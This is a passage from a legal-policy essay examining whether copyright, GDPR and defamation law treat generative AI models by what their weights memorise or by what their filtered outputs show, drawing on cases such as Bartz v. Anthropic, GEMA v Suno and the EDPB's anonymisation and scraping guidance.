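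A developer might object that a law's purpose is hard to establish and that the legislature agreed only on the words. This objection is serious because laws are often bargains. France and Italy wanted a flat emissions limit, Germany wanted a steeper allowance for heavy cars, and the final rule was a compromise. A carmaker that kept selling heavy cars under the looser target was using a term that governments had deliberately negotiated, so it would be odd to accuse it of defeating the rule's purpose. Similarly, McBarnet reported that the British panel that enforced accounting standards made little use of its broad powers, partly out of concern that it should not use them against something that Parliament, "rightly or wrongly, wrote in".

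The objection is strongest where lawmakers knew that companies could either remove material from a model or suppress it, and chose to regulate outputs. It is much weaker where they never considered the difference, as with laws on copying, personal records or defamation drafted before chatbots existed. Those lawmakers had no reason to ask whether a company could hold information that it couldn't locate and could barely delete, but could hide from everyone. They did not choose filters by leaving weights out of the law, and a court applying such a law to a language model has to work out which harm it was meant to prevent.

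## Does copyright law judge what a model outputs or what it contains?

Judges who apply copyright law to chatbots have to consider both what a model prints and what it stores. A model trained on a novel may memorise a chapter, storing it in its weights so that someone could reproduce it nearly word for word, even if the model never prints it for a user. An output filter is enough if only printing the chapter infringes copyright, but if storing it also infringes, the developer needs a licence or a model that doesn't contain the chapter.

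*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. Most of them challenge the use of works for training, and a growing number concern outputs. Courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when a German court and a British court gave opposite answers on whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised. American courts have not yet decided that question.

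### When do weights count as a copy?

Under the EU's 2001 copyright directive, authors control reproduction of their work "by any means and in any form". The American statute defines copies as material objects that hold a work in fixed form, from which people can perceive or reproduce it, if necessary with a machine. Both definitions easily cover an MP3 file, even though the file, like a language model, is a string of numbers that needs software to produce anything people can perceive. A language model is harder to classify because chance usually plays a part in its output. An MP3 player produces the same song every time, but a model given the same prompt twice may produce the song only once.

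Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. By their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can, by any means, reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model. They distinguish this from regurgitation, in which the model generates such a copy. Memorisation happens during training, whereas regurgitation also depends on the design of the whole system, including any filter.

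Lemley and Cooper don't expect American judges to go this far. They think the most likely result under current law is a functional test, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if it is easy to make the model output the work. They find this unsatisfying as policy. Cooper also co-wrote the paper on the five mismatches in machine unlearning. Lemley has represented AI developers in several of these cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

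The functional test could still reward suppression, even though it appears to be a model-level rule. Suppose a model, given the first line of a chapter, recites the rest in one attempt out of 10. The developer trains it to decline, and the rate falls to one in 10 million. If a court tests the model as ordinary users find it, extraction is no longer straightforward, so the model no longer legally contains a copy. But if an expert could restore the old rate with an hour of fine-tuning, the model still contains the chapter under Grimmelmann's definition. A judge who adopts the functional test will have to decide how much effort an expert may put into extracting the text.

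### The American fair use rulings

The main American rulings so far concern fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered a claim by three authors whose books Anthropic had copied to train the models behind Claude.

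Alsup described four copies of each book that Anthropic selected for training. Engineers made a working copy, then a cleaned copy without headers and page numbers, then a copy with the text converted into number sequences. The fourth was a "compressed" copy inside the finished model. The authors contended that the models had memorised their books almost verbatim and could have reproduced them on request. Alsup assumed this was true because Anthropic was asking for a ruling without a trial, which required him to draw factual inferences in the authors' favour. He did not make a finding that the books were in the weights.

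Anthropic won on training anyway. It had put separate software between users and the model to filter both prompts and answers, and the authors didn't allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Alsup compared this to Google Books, where Google limited how many snippets of a scanned book each user could see so that people couldn't read the book through the search tool. He wrote that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies served a transformative use, meaning one with a new purpose. He added that if users had seen infringing outputs, the authors "would have a different case".

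It is hard to say how much the filters contributed to this result. The authors challenged only the inputs, and Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025) points out that the question of whether outputs are fair use was not before the court. Still, a very generous assumption about the weights in the authors' favour did not help them. A developer's lawyer who read the order would advise the company to install a good filter and would see little reason to spend money on reducing memorisation. The filters may even have needed their own copies of books to compare answers against, but Alsup did not address this because neither side raised it.

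Alsup held, however, that building a permanent internal library of pirated books was not fair use, even though no user ever saw the files. Anthropic had downloaded over seven million such books, including some it had decided never to use for training. Alsup rejected the idea that an exciting product excuses every hidden step behind it. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy or retrain any models, so it could keep any copies contained in their weights.

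Meta won a similar case, Kadrey v. Meta, in the same month. According to Lemley and Cooper, the judge found that training on the books was fair use, but emphasised that the authors had not presented enough evidence about the effect on the market for their books. He also dismissed a claim that the model was an infringing "derivative work", a legal term for adaptations such as translations and films. Lemley and Cooper think such claims leave the memorisation question open. The claimants argued that a model is by definition derived from all its training data, which is different from showing that a particular book can be extracted from it.

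A filter prevents only some of the harm that authors allege in these cases. It can stop a reader from getting a novel out of a chatbot instead of buying it, but it doesn't stop people from writing and selling competing books with the model's help. Alsup accepted that Claude could help people do this, but he did not think copyright protected the authors against it. If another judge disagreed, the developer would have the same problem whether it had suppressed the training books or removed every trace of their wording.

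### Munich's rule against memorisation

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, has won two cases in Munich under a much stricter approach. The first, decided in November 2025, concerned song lyrics by nine German authors. The court held that OpenAI's models GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* explains that the court treated storage in the model and recital by the chatbot as separate infringements. The court found that storage infringed copyright even though the model held the lyrics only as probability values.

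The judges thought they could leave open exactly how memorisation works. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes how a claimant can demonstrate memorisation by giving the model simple prompts, with no online search, and seeing whether it repeatedly returns the same or largely similar text.

The ruling does not ban training on copyrighted works. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns, and Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as applying that exception to training that doesn't lead to memorisation. This is about as close as any court has come to a rule about what a model contains. A developer that wanted to rely on the exception would have a reason to keep songs out of the weights, for example by deleting duplicate lyrics from the training data so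 that each song appears less often.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the decision for treating several stages of training as one. Collecting and cleaning texts plainly involves copying them, but the developer can then delete the collection, leaving a huge matrix of weights that nobody can simply open. This objection seems weak if it means only that people can't read the weights, since they can't read an MP3 either. It is stronger as a complaint about evidence, because anyone can check what an MP3 contains by playing it, whereas a model's answers depend on the prompt, chance and any controls the developer has added.

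The evidence was the central issue in the second case, against the American music generator Suno. On 31 July 2026 Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing five songs and the refrain of a sixth in Germany as "parameters or other data structures", which it had done in versions 3.5 and 4 of its software. The order also covered training in the United States, offering the model to the German public, and the infringing outputs. For each breach, Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000, or those responsible face up to six months' imprisonment.

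No output filter could satisfy the order about storage. Suno might technically comply with it by moving the model off servers in Germany, with the songs still in the weights, but the order against offering such a model to the German public seems to rule that out. Neither Munich ruling is final. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the OpenAI case is under appeal, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that Suno could appeal too.

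GEMA had to show that melodies were stored in weights it could not examine. Suno accepted that it had trained on all six songs, so they argued about what the training had left behind. GEMA's employees and lawyers typed in a song's original lyrics, its title and a rough style, such as "Latino Pop" for "Mambo No. 5". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Then they entered the identical prompt again and again:

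| Song | Number of identical prompts |
|---|---|
| Mambo No. 5 (refrain) | 4 |
| Rasputin | 8 |
| Forever Young | 12 |
| Daddy Cool | 14 |
| Big in Japan | 124 |
| Atemlos durch die Nacht | 176 |

GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing music and that it had chosen the clearest example for each song. Suno replied that the 338 attempts showed how hard GEMA had worked to provoke a match. It argued that the lyrics had supplied much of the music, because their syllable count and stress constrain a melody's rhythm and shape. It also argued that its parameters had too little room for even 1% of the training data, and asked why these six songs, out of millions, would have been stored. They may have been stored because all six are famous, and models tend to memorise whatever appears many times in their training data.

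The court sided with GEMA. According to Conventus Law, it reasoned that if an output reproduced the original melody and the prompt had not supplied it, the melody could only have come from the model. The court accepted that a user can steer a model with suggestive prompts, but it did not count repeating a prompt as steering, because the prompt, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same each time. Having ruled out chance and steering, the judges considered one output per song sufficient. They refused to commission an expert opinion because Suno had not engaged with the studies in evidence or offered another explanation.

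The court was right that repetition doesn't put a melody into the model, but repetition does make a chance match more likely. If each attempt has a probability p of matching by chance, then n attempts produce at least one match with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, very crudely, that the lyrics and genre leave two plausible choices for each note. Each attempt would then match a 10-note phrase about once in 1,000 times, and 176 attempts would produce at least one match about 16% of the time. For a 40-note melody, that chance falls to about one in 6 billion. A single matching output is therefore very strong evidence that the model contains the melody if the match is long, but rather weak evidence if the match is a short, conventional phrase. The judges did examine the matches closely. They played all the recordings aloud at the hearing, and PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court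 sets 250,000 euro penalty* describes them as doing their own musicological analysis.

Suno had trained its model in the United States, and the Munich judges applied American law to the claim about training. Suno relied on Bartz and Kadrey, which it described as the only two American decisions on the issue. But the plaintiffs in Bartz had alleged no infringing outputs, whereas GEMA had produced one for every song. PPC Land reports that the court concluded that fair use does not protect the training of a music generator whose outputs reproduce the works it was trained on. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* likewise summarises the holding on training as depending on whether the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. Both the Munich judges and Alsup gave great weight to outputs, though they disagreed about a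 good deal else.

### London, Luxembourg and the EU's code

The British case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images argued that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs. The High Court in London disagreed because, according to Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, the model did not store them. The London and Munich rulings may differ partly on the facts, since a court that thinks nothing is stored doesn't have to decide whether storing it in weights would infringe. Getty had also complained about outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, so suppression was enough to end that part of the dispute.

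The EU's top court now has its first case on generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, using as its example an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked to summarise the article, Gemini added a 25-metre pool and some worried critics, neither of which was in the original. Szpunar (2026) gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on 3 November as advocate general, an adviser whose views the judges often follow but don't have to.

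Szpunar's main advice has little to do with weights, because Gemini fetches news articles from the web while it is answering. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar thinks a chatbot can infringe a publisher's rights if it gets round a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer follows an article's storytelling so closely that readers no longer need the original. Google could deal with both problems by changing what Gemini fetches and how it paraphrases. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* interprets the opinion as a warning to developers to prevent their systems from reproducing news articles, which is a reason to invest in suppression.

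The Hungarian court had also asked about training. Szpunar considered those questions hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and he advised the judges not to answer them. He still discussed both the training process and the trained model, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. In general, he thinks the exception for text and data mining permits training on protected works. If the judges take his advice, they won't decide in this case whether a trained model is a reproduction of what it has memorised. The case was still before them in mid-November, when Schrepel (2026) wrote about it in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*.

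In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice to help AI developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to respect machine-readable opt-outs when they collect data from the web. They also agree to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent their models from generating infringing copies of training material, and to forbid infringing uses in their terms. These commitments cover a model's training data and outputs, but they don't limit what its weights may memorise. A signatory could meet the commitment on outputs by cleaning its training data so that the model memorises less, or by suppressing what the model has memorised.

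### The problem of proof

At the Luxembourg hearing, a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged a risk that chatbots memorise text. They answered that the risk cannot be completely ruled out with statistical systems, but that there was no evidence that this model had reproduced specific articles, Eunseo Hong reported in Courthouse News. Any developer whose chatbot never shows a memorised work can say the same. This is a problem for the Munich approach, because the court prohibited memorisation but GEMA used outputs to prove it. A developer that suppresses outputs well enough can therefore leave claimants without evidence to bring to court.

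Suno's defence shows how this could happen. Suno told the court that it had filters that reliably stopped users from entering copyrighted lyrics word for word. GEMA answered that the filters had not been in place when it sued, and that they prevented only regurgitation, not memorisation. If storage is an infringement in itself, GEMA's second point is correct. But GEMA had put the original lyrics into all 338 of its prompts. If Suno had installed the filters a year earlier and they worked as it said, they would have rejected every prompt. The melodies would still have been in the weights, but GEMA would have needed another way to find them.

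A failed search is much weaker evidence that a model hasn't memorised a work when the model has a filter. Suppose a songwriter thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has memorised her song. Her tests never give a false alarm. Without a filter, they would expose a memorised song 80% of the time, so if they find nothing, she should lower her estimate to about 17%. With a filter, they would expose a memorised song only 2% of the time, so finding nothing should lower her estimate only to about 49%. Because she has to prove her case, she loses if the search fails, even when the filter means she has learned almost nothing from it.

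In the earlier cost model, q_S was the chance that a developer who suppresses a record later fails the legal test. Under the Munich rule, q_S is the chance that someone proves memorisation, which may be far lower than the chance that the model has memorised something. A rule about weights can therefore give developers nearly the same incentive as a rule about outputs.

A filter has to be almost perfect to defeat a patient claimant, because the Munich court accepted one output per song and did not hold repeated attempts against GEMA. Suno's $30 monthly subscription covers 2,000 tracks. If a filter let through a recognisable copy once in every 1,000 tracks, a claimant who used a month's allowance on one song would have about an 86% chance of getting at least one copy. A developer facing such claimants may decide it is safer not to have the song in the weights, or it may block the title and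 lyrics altogether, which also frustrates people who want to write a parody.

Claimants can sometimes find evidence other than outputs. The record in Bartz included an internal document with the remark that the models memorised "A LOT, like A LOT". Claimants in American courts get broad access to such documents, but only once their lawsuit is under way. GEMA argued that Suno should have to explain the suspicious outputs, because the technical work had happened inside the company and outsiders had no direct access to the model. The court held Suno's lack of an alternative explanation against it, but this helps only claimants who already have a suspicious output.

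How hard it is to prove memorisation also depends on the developer. Claimants can test an open-weight model without the developer's filters, and Lemley and Cooper note that researchers have already extracted nearly verbatim text of some copyrighted works from some models. If a company keeps its weights private, its model could have memorised the same works, but this would be much harder to prove. So if claimants have to prove memorisation from outputs, a rule against it favours companies that keep their models closed as well as those that suppress memorised text.

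A court could reduce this advantage by letting an independent expert test a private model with its filters switched off. Neither Alsup nor the Munich judges did so. Alsup assumed memorisation in the authors' favour and still ruled against them on training, and the Munich judges thought GEMA's recordings had already proved memorisation.

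## When a person demands deletion or correction, is blocking the output enough?

In a copyright case, the claimant has to prove what a model contains, usually from its outputs. European data protection law places more of that burden on the company. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the "controller" must show that it follows the rules. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The GDPR also gives people two rights that appear to require removal. They can make a company erase data about them in certain circumstances, such as when the company processed it unlawfully (Article 17), and correct inaccurate data (Article 16). The company normally has a month to respond, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

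The wording of the GDPR suggests that blocking data is different from erasing it. Article 18 gives people a separate right to restrict the use of their data, for instance while a company checks whether a disputed record is accurate. The preamble lists making data unavailable to users as one way to restrict its use. If a bank hid the false record about Verrin from its cashiers but kept it, nobody would say the bank had erased it.

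### Do the weights contain personal data?

A developer can reply that a model is not like a bank's files. Both rights cover only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores none, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only mathematical relationships between them. On that view, people can demand erasure or correction of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of the model itself, so a reliable filter would give Verrin everything he could legally demand.

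The Irish authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The board thinks such data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it, and that software may be able to extract it even though people can't read the parameters.

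Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts personal data about them directly from the model, with little or no querying, and that somebody obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else, given the cost, the time, the available technology and who has access to the model.

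This is a legal version of recoverability, since it depends on how much effort it takes to extract the data. But the EDPB doesn't set a threshold for that effort, such as the 500 steps of fine-tuning a technical test might specify, so an authority applying the opinion has to decide case by case what is reasonable.

An output filter would rarely be enough to pass the EDPB's test. The EDPB observes that measures aimed at outputs may make it harder to obtain data by querying the model but leave direct extraction unaffected. It wants authorities to consider direct access to the model, including unintended access, such as through a leak. It also warns that withstanding known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. If the company's documents don't convince the authority that it took effective measures, the authority can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate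 compliance. A lack of evidence can therefore count against the developer, whereas a songwriter who found no evidence would lose her case.

However, the test is so strict that it may do little to encourage removal. Suppose a model's training data mention 50 million people and the developer removes all but 50 of them. Someone can still extract data about those 50, so the model isn't anonymous, and the developer is still subject to the GDPR despite all that work. Removing only Verrin's record wouldn't take the model outside the GDPR either. Partial removal may still reduce fines or help in other ways, but it doesn't bring the main benefit of exemption from the GDPR.

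A developer that can anonymise its model gains a substantial legal benefit. According to the EDPB, if a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully but then truly anonymised the model, the GDPR would no longer apply to running it, and the earlier illegality should not affect its use. If personal data remain in the model, the illegality can also affect whether later uses are lawful, and another company that wants to deploy the model should first check how the developer made it.

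### Anonymous to whom?

In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which makes the "means" test more precise. The draft updates a 2014 opinion that the board had told authorities to use when assessing AI models. Under the draft, the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. For example, a hospital might send a research institute excerpts from patient records that the hospital can link to names but the institute cannot.

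Under the draft's three criteria, data are safely anonymous if, roughly, nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer something about them from it. Data that fail any of them need further analysis.

The board makes it hard for an organisation to dismiss a method of identification as unrealistic. If a business partner lacks the skill to identify people but could easily hire someone who has it, that method counts. The board cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives change and people also identify others by accident. A contract that forbids identification carries less weight than a law that does, and even a legal ban may not be enough if there is evidence that people ignore it. In one of the board's examples, a media company wants to share data that nobody can link to individuals without information on the company's servers. Because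 the company's security is out of date and hackers have broken into its systems before, the data are not anonymous in relation to the hackers.

If an authority applied this reasoning to language models, the developer of an open-weight model would find it hard to claim that the model is anonymous. It couldn't assume that the people who download the model lack the skill to extract data, and a licence that forbids extraction would help only a little. A closed model might be anonymous for its users but not for its developer. A user who sees only filtered answers may have no realistic way to reach the record about Verrin, but the developer's engineers can switch off the filter. For the developer, the record would therefore still be personal data, and Verrin could still demand its erasure. European regulators have looked to search engines for part of the answer to what the developer would then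 have to do.

### How search engines made hiding respectable

Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, complained that searching his name on Google led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction to recover his debts. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that Google could have to remove the links from the results for his name. The newspaper did not have to take down the notices, and people could still find them through Google with other searches. This remedy, called delisting, suppresses information without removing it from the web. The court accepted it because much of the harm came from the search engine itself, which let anyone assemble a profile of a person by typing a name.

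A filter on Verrin's name does much the same. So regulators and judges who had dealt with search engines before chatbots already knew of a remedy that acted on outputs and that people found useful.

France's data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for refusing to delist results on all its sites worldwide. In September 2019, the court ruled that EU law did not require this. Google had to delist across the EU and, where necessary, take steps that prevented or at least seriously discouraged people in the EU from reaching the links through its other sites. National authorities could still order worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against freedom of information. A territorial limit suits suppression, because a developer can filter answers about Verrin in Europe and leave them unchanged in Texas, but it can't remove his record from a single set of weights only for Europe. Removing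 the record would therefore go further than the ruling requires of search engines.

On the same day, the court decided GC and Others, in which four people in France wanted Google to delist pages about matters such as their politics, religion and criminal proceedings. European law generally prohibits companies from processing such sensitive data. Applied literally, the prohibition would have made search engines nearly impossible to run, since Google can't check every page before indexing it. The court held that the prohibition applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google had to check a page's sensitive contents when the person concerned asked it to.

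The judges also said that even if Google may keep a link to a report of old criminal proceedings, it has to arrange the results so that the overall picture reflects the person's current legal position, for example by putting a report of an acquittal first. This makes the correction by changing the output, and a chatbot that searches the web could do something similar for Verrin.

### Filters now, unlearning later

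The EDPB relies on GC and Others in a second draft of July 2026, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). Web scraping means collecting material from websites automatically, and a company that does it on a large scale will almost certainly pick up sensitive data by accident. The board thinks that the court's reasoning may help such a company, provided that its activity is relevantly similar to a search engine's and that it didn't intend to collect the data. In return, the company has to take at least these measures, which the board sets out in paragraph 74:

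1. Before collection, it defines precise criteria and filters out sensitive data and websites that typically contain them.
2. After collection, it deletes any sensitive data it finds in its datasets, including when a person makes a plausible request.
3. During development, it prevents people from extracting sensitive data from the model, tests the model against attacks and adds output filters.
4. Once the model is in use, it monitors the outputs. If sensitive data appear, it immediately takes steps to stop them, such as strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts.

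The board adds that in the longer term, unlearning or something equally effective "should also be considered is necessary". The sentence contains a typing error, and it matters how the board corrects it, since "if necessary" would be much weaker than "and is necessary". The board then says more clearly that unlearning may provide an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data.

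The draft calls for more than output filtering. It also calls for preventing extraction, which concerns the model itself, and for deleting the data from the datasets, which should keep them out of the next model. But for the model already in use, the only immediate requirement is to change the outputs. Elsewhere in the draft, the board explains that this is because companies cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current technology.

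Paragraph 74 also applies only to "special categories" of data, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. If one of the three web pages mentioned that Verrin had epilepsy, the paragraph would cover that detail. The GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a different article, so the paragraph would cover his supposed fraud conviction only by analogy.

Filters also help companies justify their use of ordinary personal data. Most developers who scrape the web rely on a legal ground called legitimate interest, which requires them to show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's interest. If the balance is against them, they can try to shift it with safeguards. In one of the board's examples, a text generator's developer uses only freely accessible sources, limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs and helps people exercise their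 rights. The balance will generally favour that developer. A company that collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no such measures cannot rely on legitimate interest. Suppression can therefore help make the whole training project lawful, as well as settle individual complaints.

Neither draft is binding law. The EDPB accepted comments on the scraping and anonymisation guidelines until 30 October 2026, and in early December both still appeared to be only consultation versions. The board could therefore still change paragraph 74. Limiting what companies collect would reduce what they have to remove from models later, and on the last day for comments the American privacy group EPIC urged the board to go further and state plainly when companies may not scrape the web for AI training, which EPIC thinks is nearly always.

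### Does hiding the data reduce the intrusion?

Privacy World, a blog run by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, sharply criticised the scraping guidelines. Safeguards are supposed to tip the balance in a company's favour because they reduce the interference with people's rights. The blog argues that output filters don't reduce it, since the data remain in the weights and the filter only keeps them out of the output. An authority that credits filters is therefore weighing the company's effort instead of the effect on individuals.

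The same post questions the board's use of GC and Others. It argues that the court could be flexible with Google because a search engine can always undo the harm to a particular person by delisting the page at that person's request, and the person can verify that it has done so. A developer can't take one person's data out of a trained model in this way, so the board has adopted the court's flexible approach without the condition that justified it.

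Whether the blog is right depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent, and European law is meant to prevent more than one. It protects Verrin against strangers reading about his epilepsy, which a working filter largely stops. But the EDPB also recognises people's interest in keeping control over their own data, and they can lose that control even if no stranger reads anything. A filter should therefore count in the balance, but less than removal would.

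The comparison with delisting is a little too generous to search engines, because Google doesn't delete a delisted page from the web and can keep it in its index for other searches. But Google's own contribution to the harm was to connect a name with a page, and delisting undoes that connection. Delisting is also fairly easy to check. Costeja González could type his name and look at the results, but Verrin could ask a chatbot about himself 50 times, in different words, and still not know what it would tell an employer who asked about fraud cases in his town. This difference in how easily a person can check the result is probably the strongest part of the criticism.

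Defenders of the EDPB's approach can reply that the law doesn't require the impossible. Article 17 contains no general exception for erasure that is difficult or expensive, but other parts of the GDPR are more flexible. Companies must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data. Authorities choose proportionate remedies, and under the board's 2024 opinion they may consider factors including technical and financial feasibility, the risk to people, the gravity of the violation and the amount of data. They can order a company to erase part of a dataset or, if that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model. They may also take into account whether the company could fix the problem by retraining. American regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models.

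Proportionality is a strong argument against training a new model for every complaint, but a much weaker one for never removing anything. Suppose that training a model costs €50 million. Nobody would order a company to spend that on Verrin alone. But if 20,000 people have made justified requests by the time the company trains its next model, even a special training run would cost €2,500 per person, and leaving their data out of a run already planned would cost far less. Whether removal looks disproportionate therefore depends largely on whether an authority assesses the requests individually or together.

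This still leaves the old model in use for a while, and it doesn't help if the company has published the weights. Finding the data can also be hard, as the work on songs and books showed. Still, developers could mostly comply with a rule that required them to add filters immediately and exclude the data from the next training run. Paragraph 74 comes close to such a rule for sensitive data.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar compromise into the GDPR itself as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the Commission's original text, a developer that finds stray sensitive data in its datasets or model would have to remove them. If that would take disproportionate effort, it would instead have to protect them effectively from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) suggests that the measures in the EDPB's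 draft may show what safeguards the new provision would require if it becomes law.

The Commission puts removal first and makes suppression the fallback, the reverse of what paragraph 74 requires for a model in use. But the fallback is the kind of exemption that McBarnet's creative compliers look for. A developer that never invests in ways to remove data will find it easier to show that removal takes disproportionate effort. An authority could respond by asking what the developer might have done before training, when leaving out a page still took little effort.

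### A blocked answer is not a corrected one

A filter does less to satisfy a request for correction than one for erasure. If Verrin asks the developer to erase a false record, a filter at least gives him something like what he wanted. But if he asks the developer to replace "convicted of fraud" with "never convicted of anything", a filter only blocks the false statement and doesn't supply the correct one.

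noyb's complaint about the public figure's date of birth, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned this gap, since OpenAI said that it could block the wrong date but not correct it. noyb argued that a company whose system can't produce accurate data about individuals should not use it to produce data about them, because technology has to follow the law and not the other way round. Taken at face value, this would rule out most of what chatbots do with names. The position is less extreme if it applies only to errors that someone has reported. The developer could then give the chatbot a verified fact to use whenever a question concerns that person, which would correct the output and leave the weights alone.

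In its complaint on behalf of Holmen, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to stop it producing inaccurate results. This is surprising, since noyb's lawyer had objected to companies merely hiding false information, and fine-tuning often only hides it. Even if OpenAI did everything noyb asked, any association between Holmen and murder in the model's weights might well survive.

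The EDPB also focuses mainly on outputs when it discusses accuracy. In its scraping draft, the board recommends using reliable sources and checking samples before training. It adds that if developers expect a model to produce personal data, those outputs should comply with the accuracy principle. This focus on outputs makes sense for invented stories like the one about Holmen, which may not come from any false page. The board recognises that a model may produce inaccurate personal data through statistical inference, and the material for the invention may even have come from a true page, such as one that gives Holmen's home town.

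### Who is responsible for a machine's false statement?

People can also sue over false statements under laws that protect reputation, which in some countries also cover companies. On 28 May 2026, the Munich court that later ruled against Suno granted an injunction to two local publishers after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked them to scams and dubious subscriptions. The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

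German courts had long protected search engines from direct liability for what they list. Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the falsehood was ordinary, but the way the court made Google liable for it was new. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the overviews use their own words, they contain claims that appear in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave victims of a machine-invented falsehood with no legal remedy, since there would be no author to sue. Google said readers can check the sources for themselves, an argument the court had already dismissed, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). In June, Google was preparing to appeal.

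The injunction only forbids Google from repeating the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, so a working filter would satisfy it. That remedy seems right for this kind of error. The overviews summarise web pages that Google finds when someone searches, so the mix-up may have happened while the system was combining them. Removing the publishers from the model's training data might have made the confusion worse, because the model would have had less information about who they were.

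Strict liability for outputs does make suppression more valuable, though. After the Munich ruling, Google could protect itself most cheaply by showing no overview for searches that mention the two publishers. The publishers would be safe from the false claims, but their customers would also lose any accurate summary.

American defamation law gives developers weaker reasons even to block an output. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The judge considered ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes, and the journalist had not believed the story. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI had been careless, as American law generally requires. A general warning takes even less work than a filter, and it removes nothing from the model or the output. OpenAI's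 position would have been weaker if Walters had reported the error and it had kept appearing. A complaint therefore gives a developer a good reason to block something quickly, which may help explain why ChatGPT once refused to discuss a handful of names.

### California's definition

California's privacy law comes closer than the EU's to mentioning models. Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". So a company can't simply argue, as Hamburg's data protection authority did, that a model by its nature can't contain personal information.

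The rights attached to this definition are narrower than European ones. Californians can make a business delete personal information that it collected from them. If Verrin had told a chatbot about his epilepsy and the developer had trained a model on the conversation, this right could apply. It wouldn't apply to the three web pages, which the developer collected from somebody else. The law also excludes much publicly available information, including much of what companies scrape from the web. The right to correct inaccurate information applies regardless of who supplied the information, but it is subject to the same exclusion. State regulations allow a business to delete disputed information instead of correcting it if the deletion doesn't harm the person.

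California's Delete Act applies to data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since August 2026, they have had to collect deletion requests from a state website at least every 45 days and act on them. Most chatbot developers probably aren't data brokers under this law, but the law could still reduce what models learn about people, because developers can't buy records that brokers have deleted. As with EPIC's proposal, the removal happens before training, when it takes little work.

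For models that already exist, much depends on how the word "capable" is read. The definition refers to AI systems, and a chatbot's filter is part of the system. A developer could argue that its chatbot, with the filter on, is not capable of outputting Verrin's medical details, so it contains no such personal information and there is nothing to delete. Verrin could answer that the system is capable of it, because it would print the details as soon as an engineer changed a setting. The developer's reading makes the law an output-level rule that a filter satisfies, while Verrin's makes it a model-level rule, so that his deletion request applies to the weights.

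## What do AI safety, content and discrimination laws measure?

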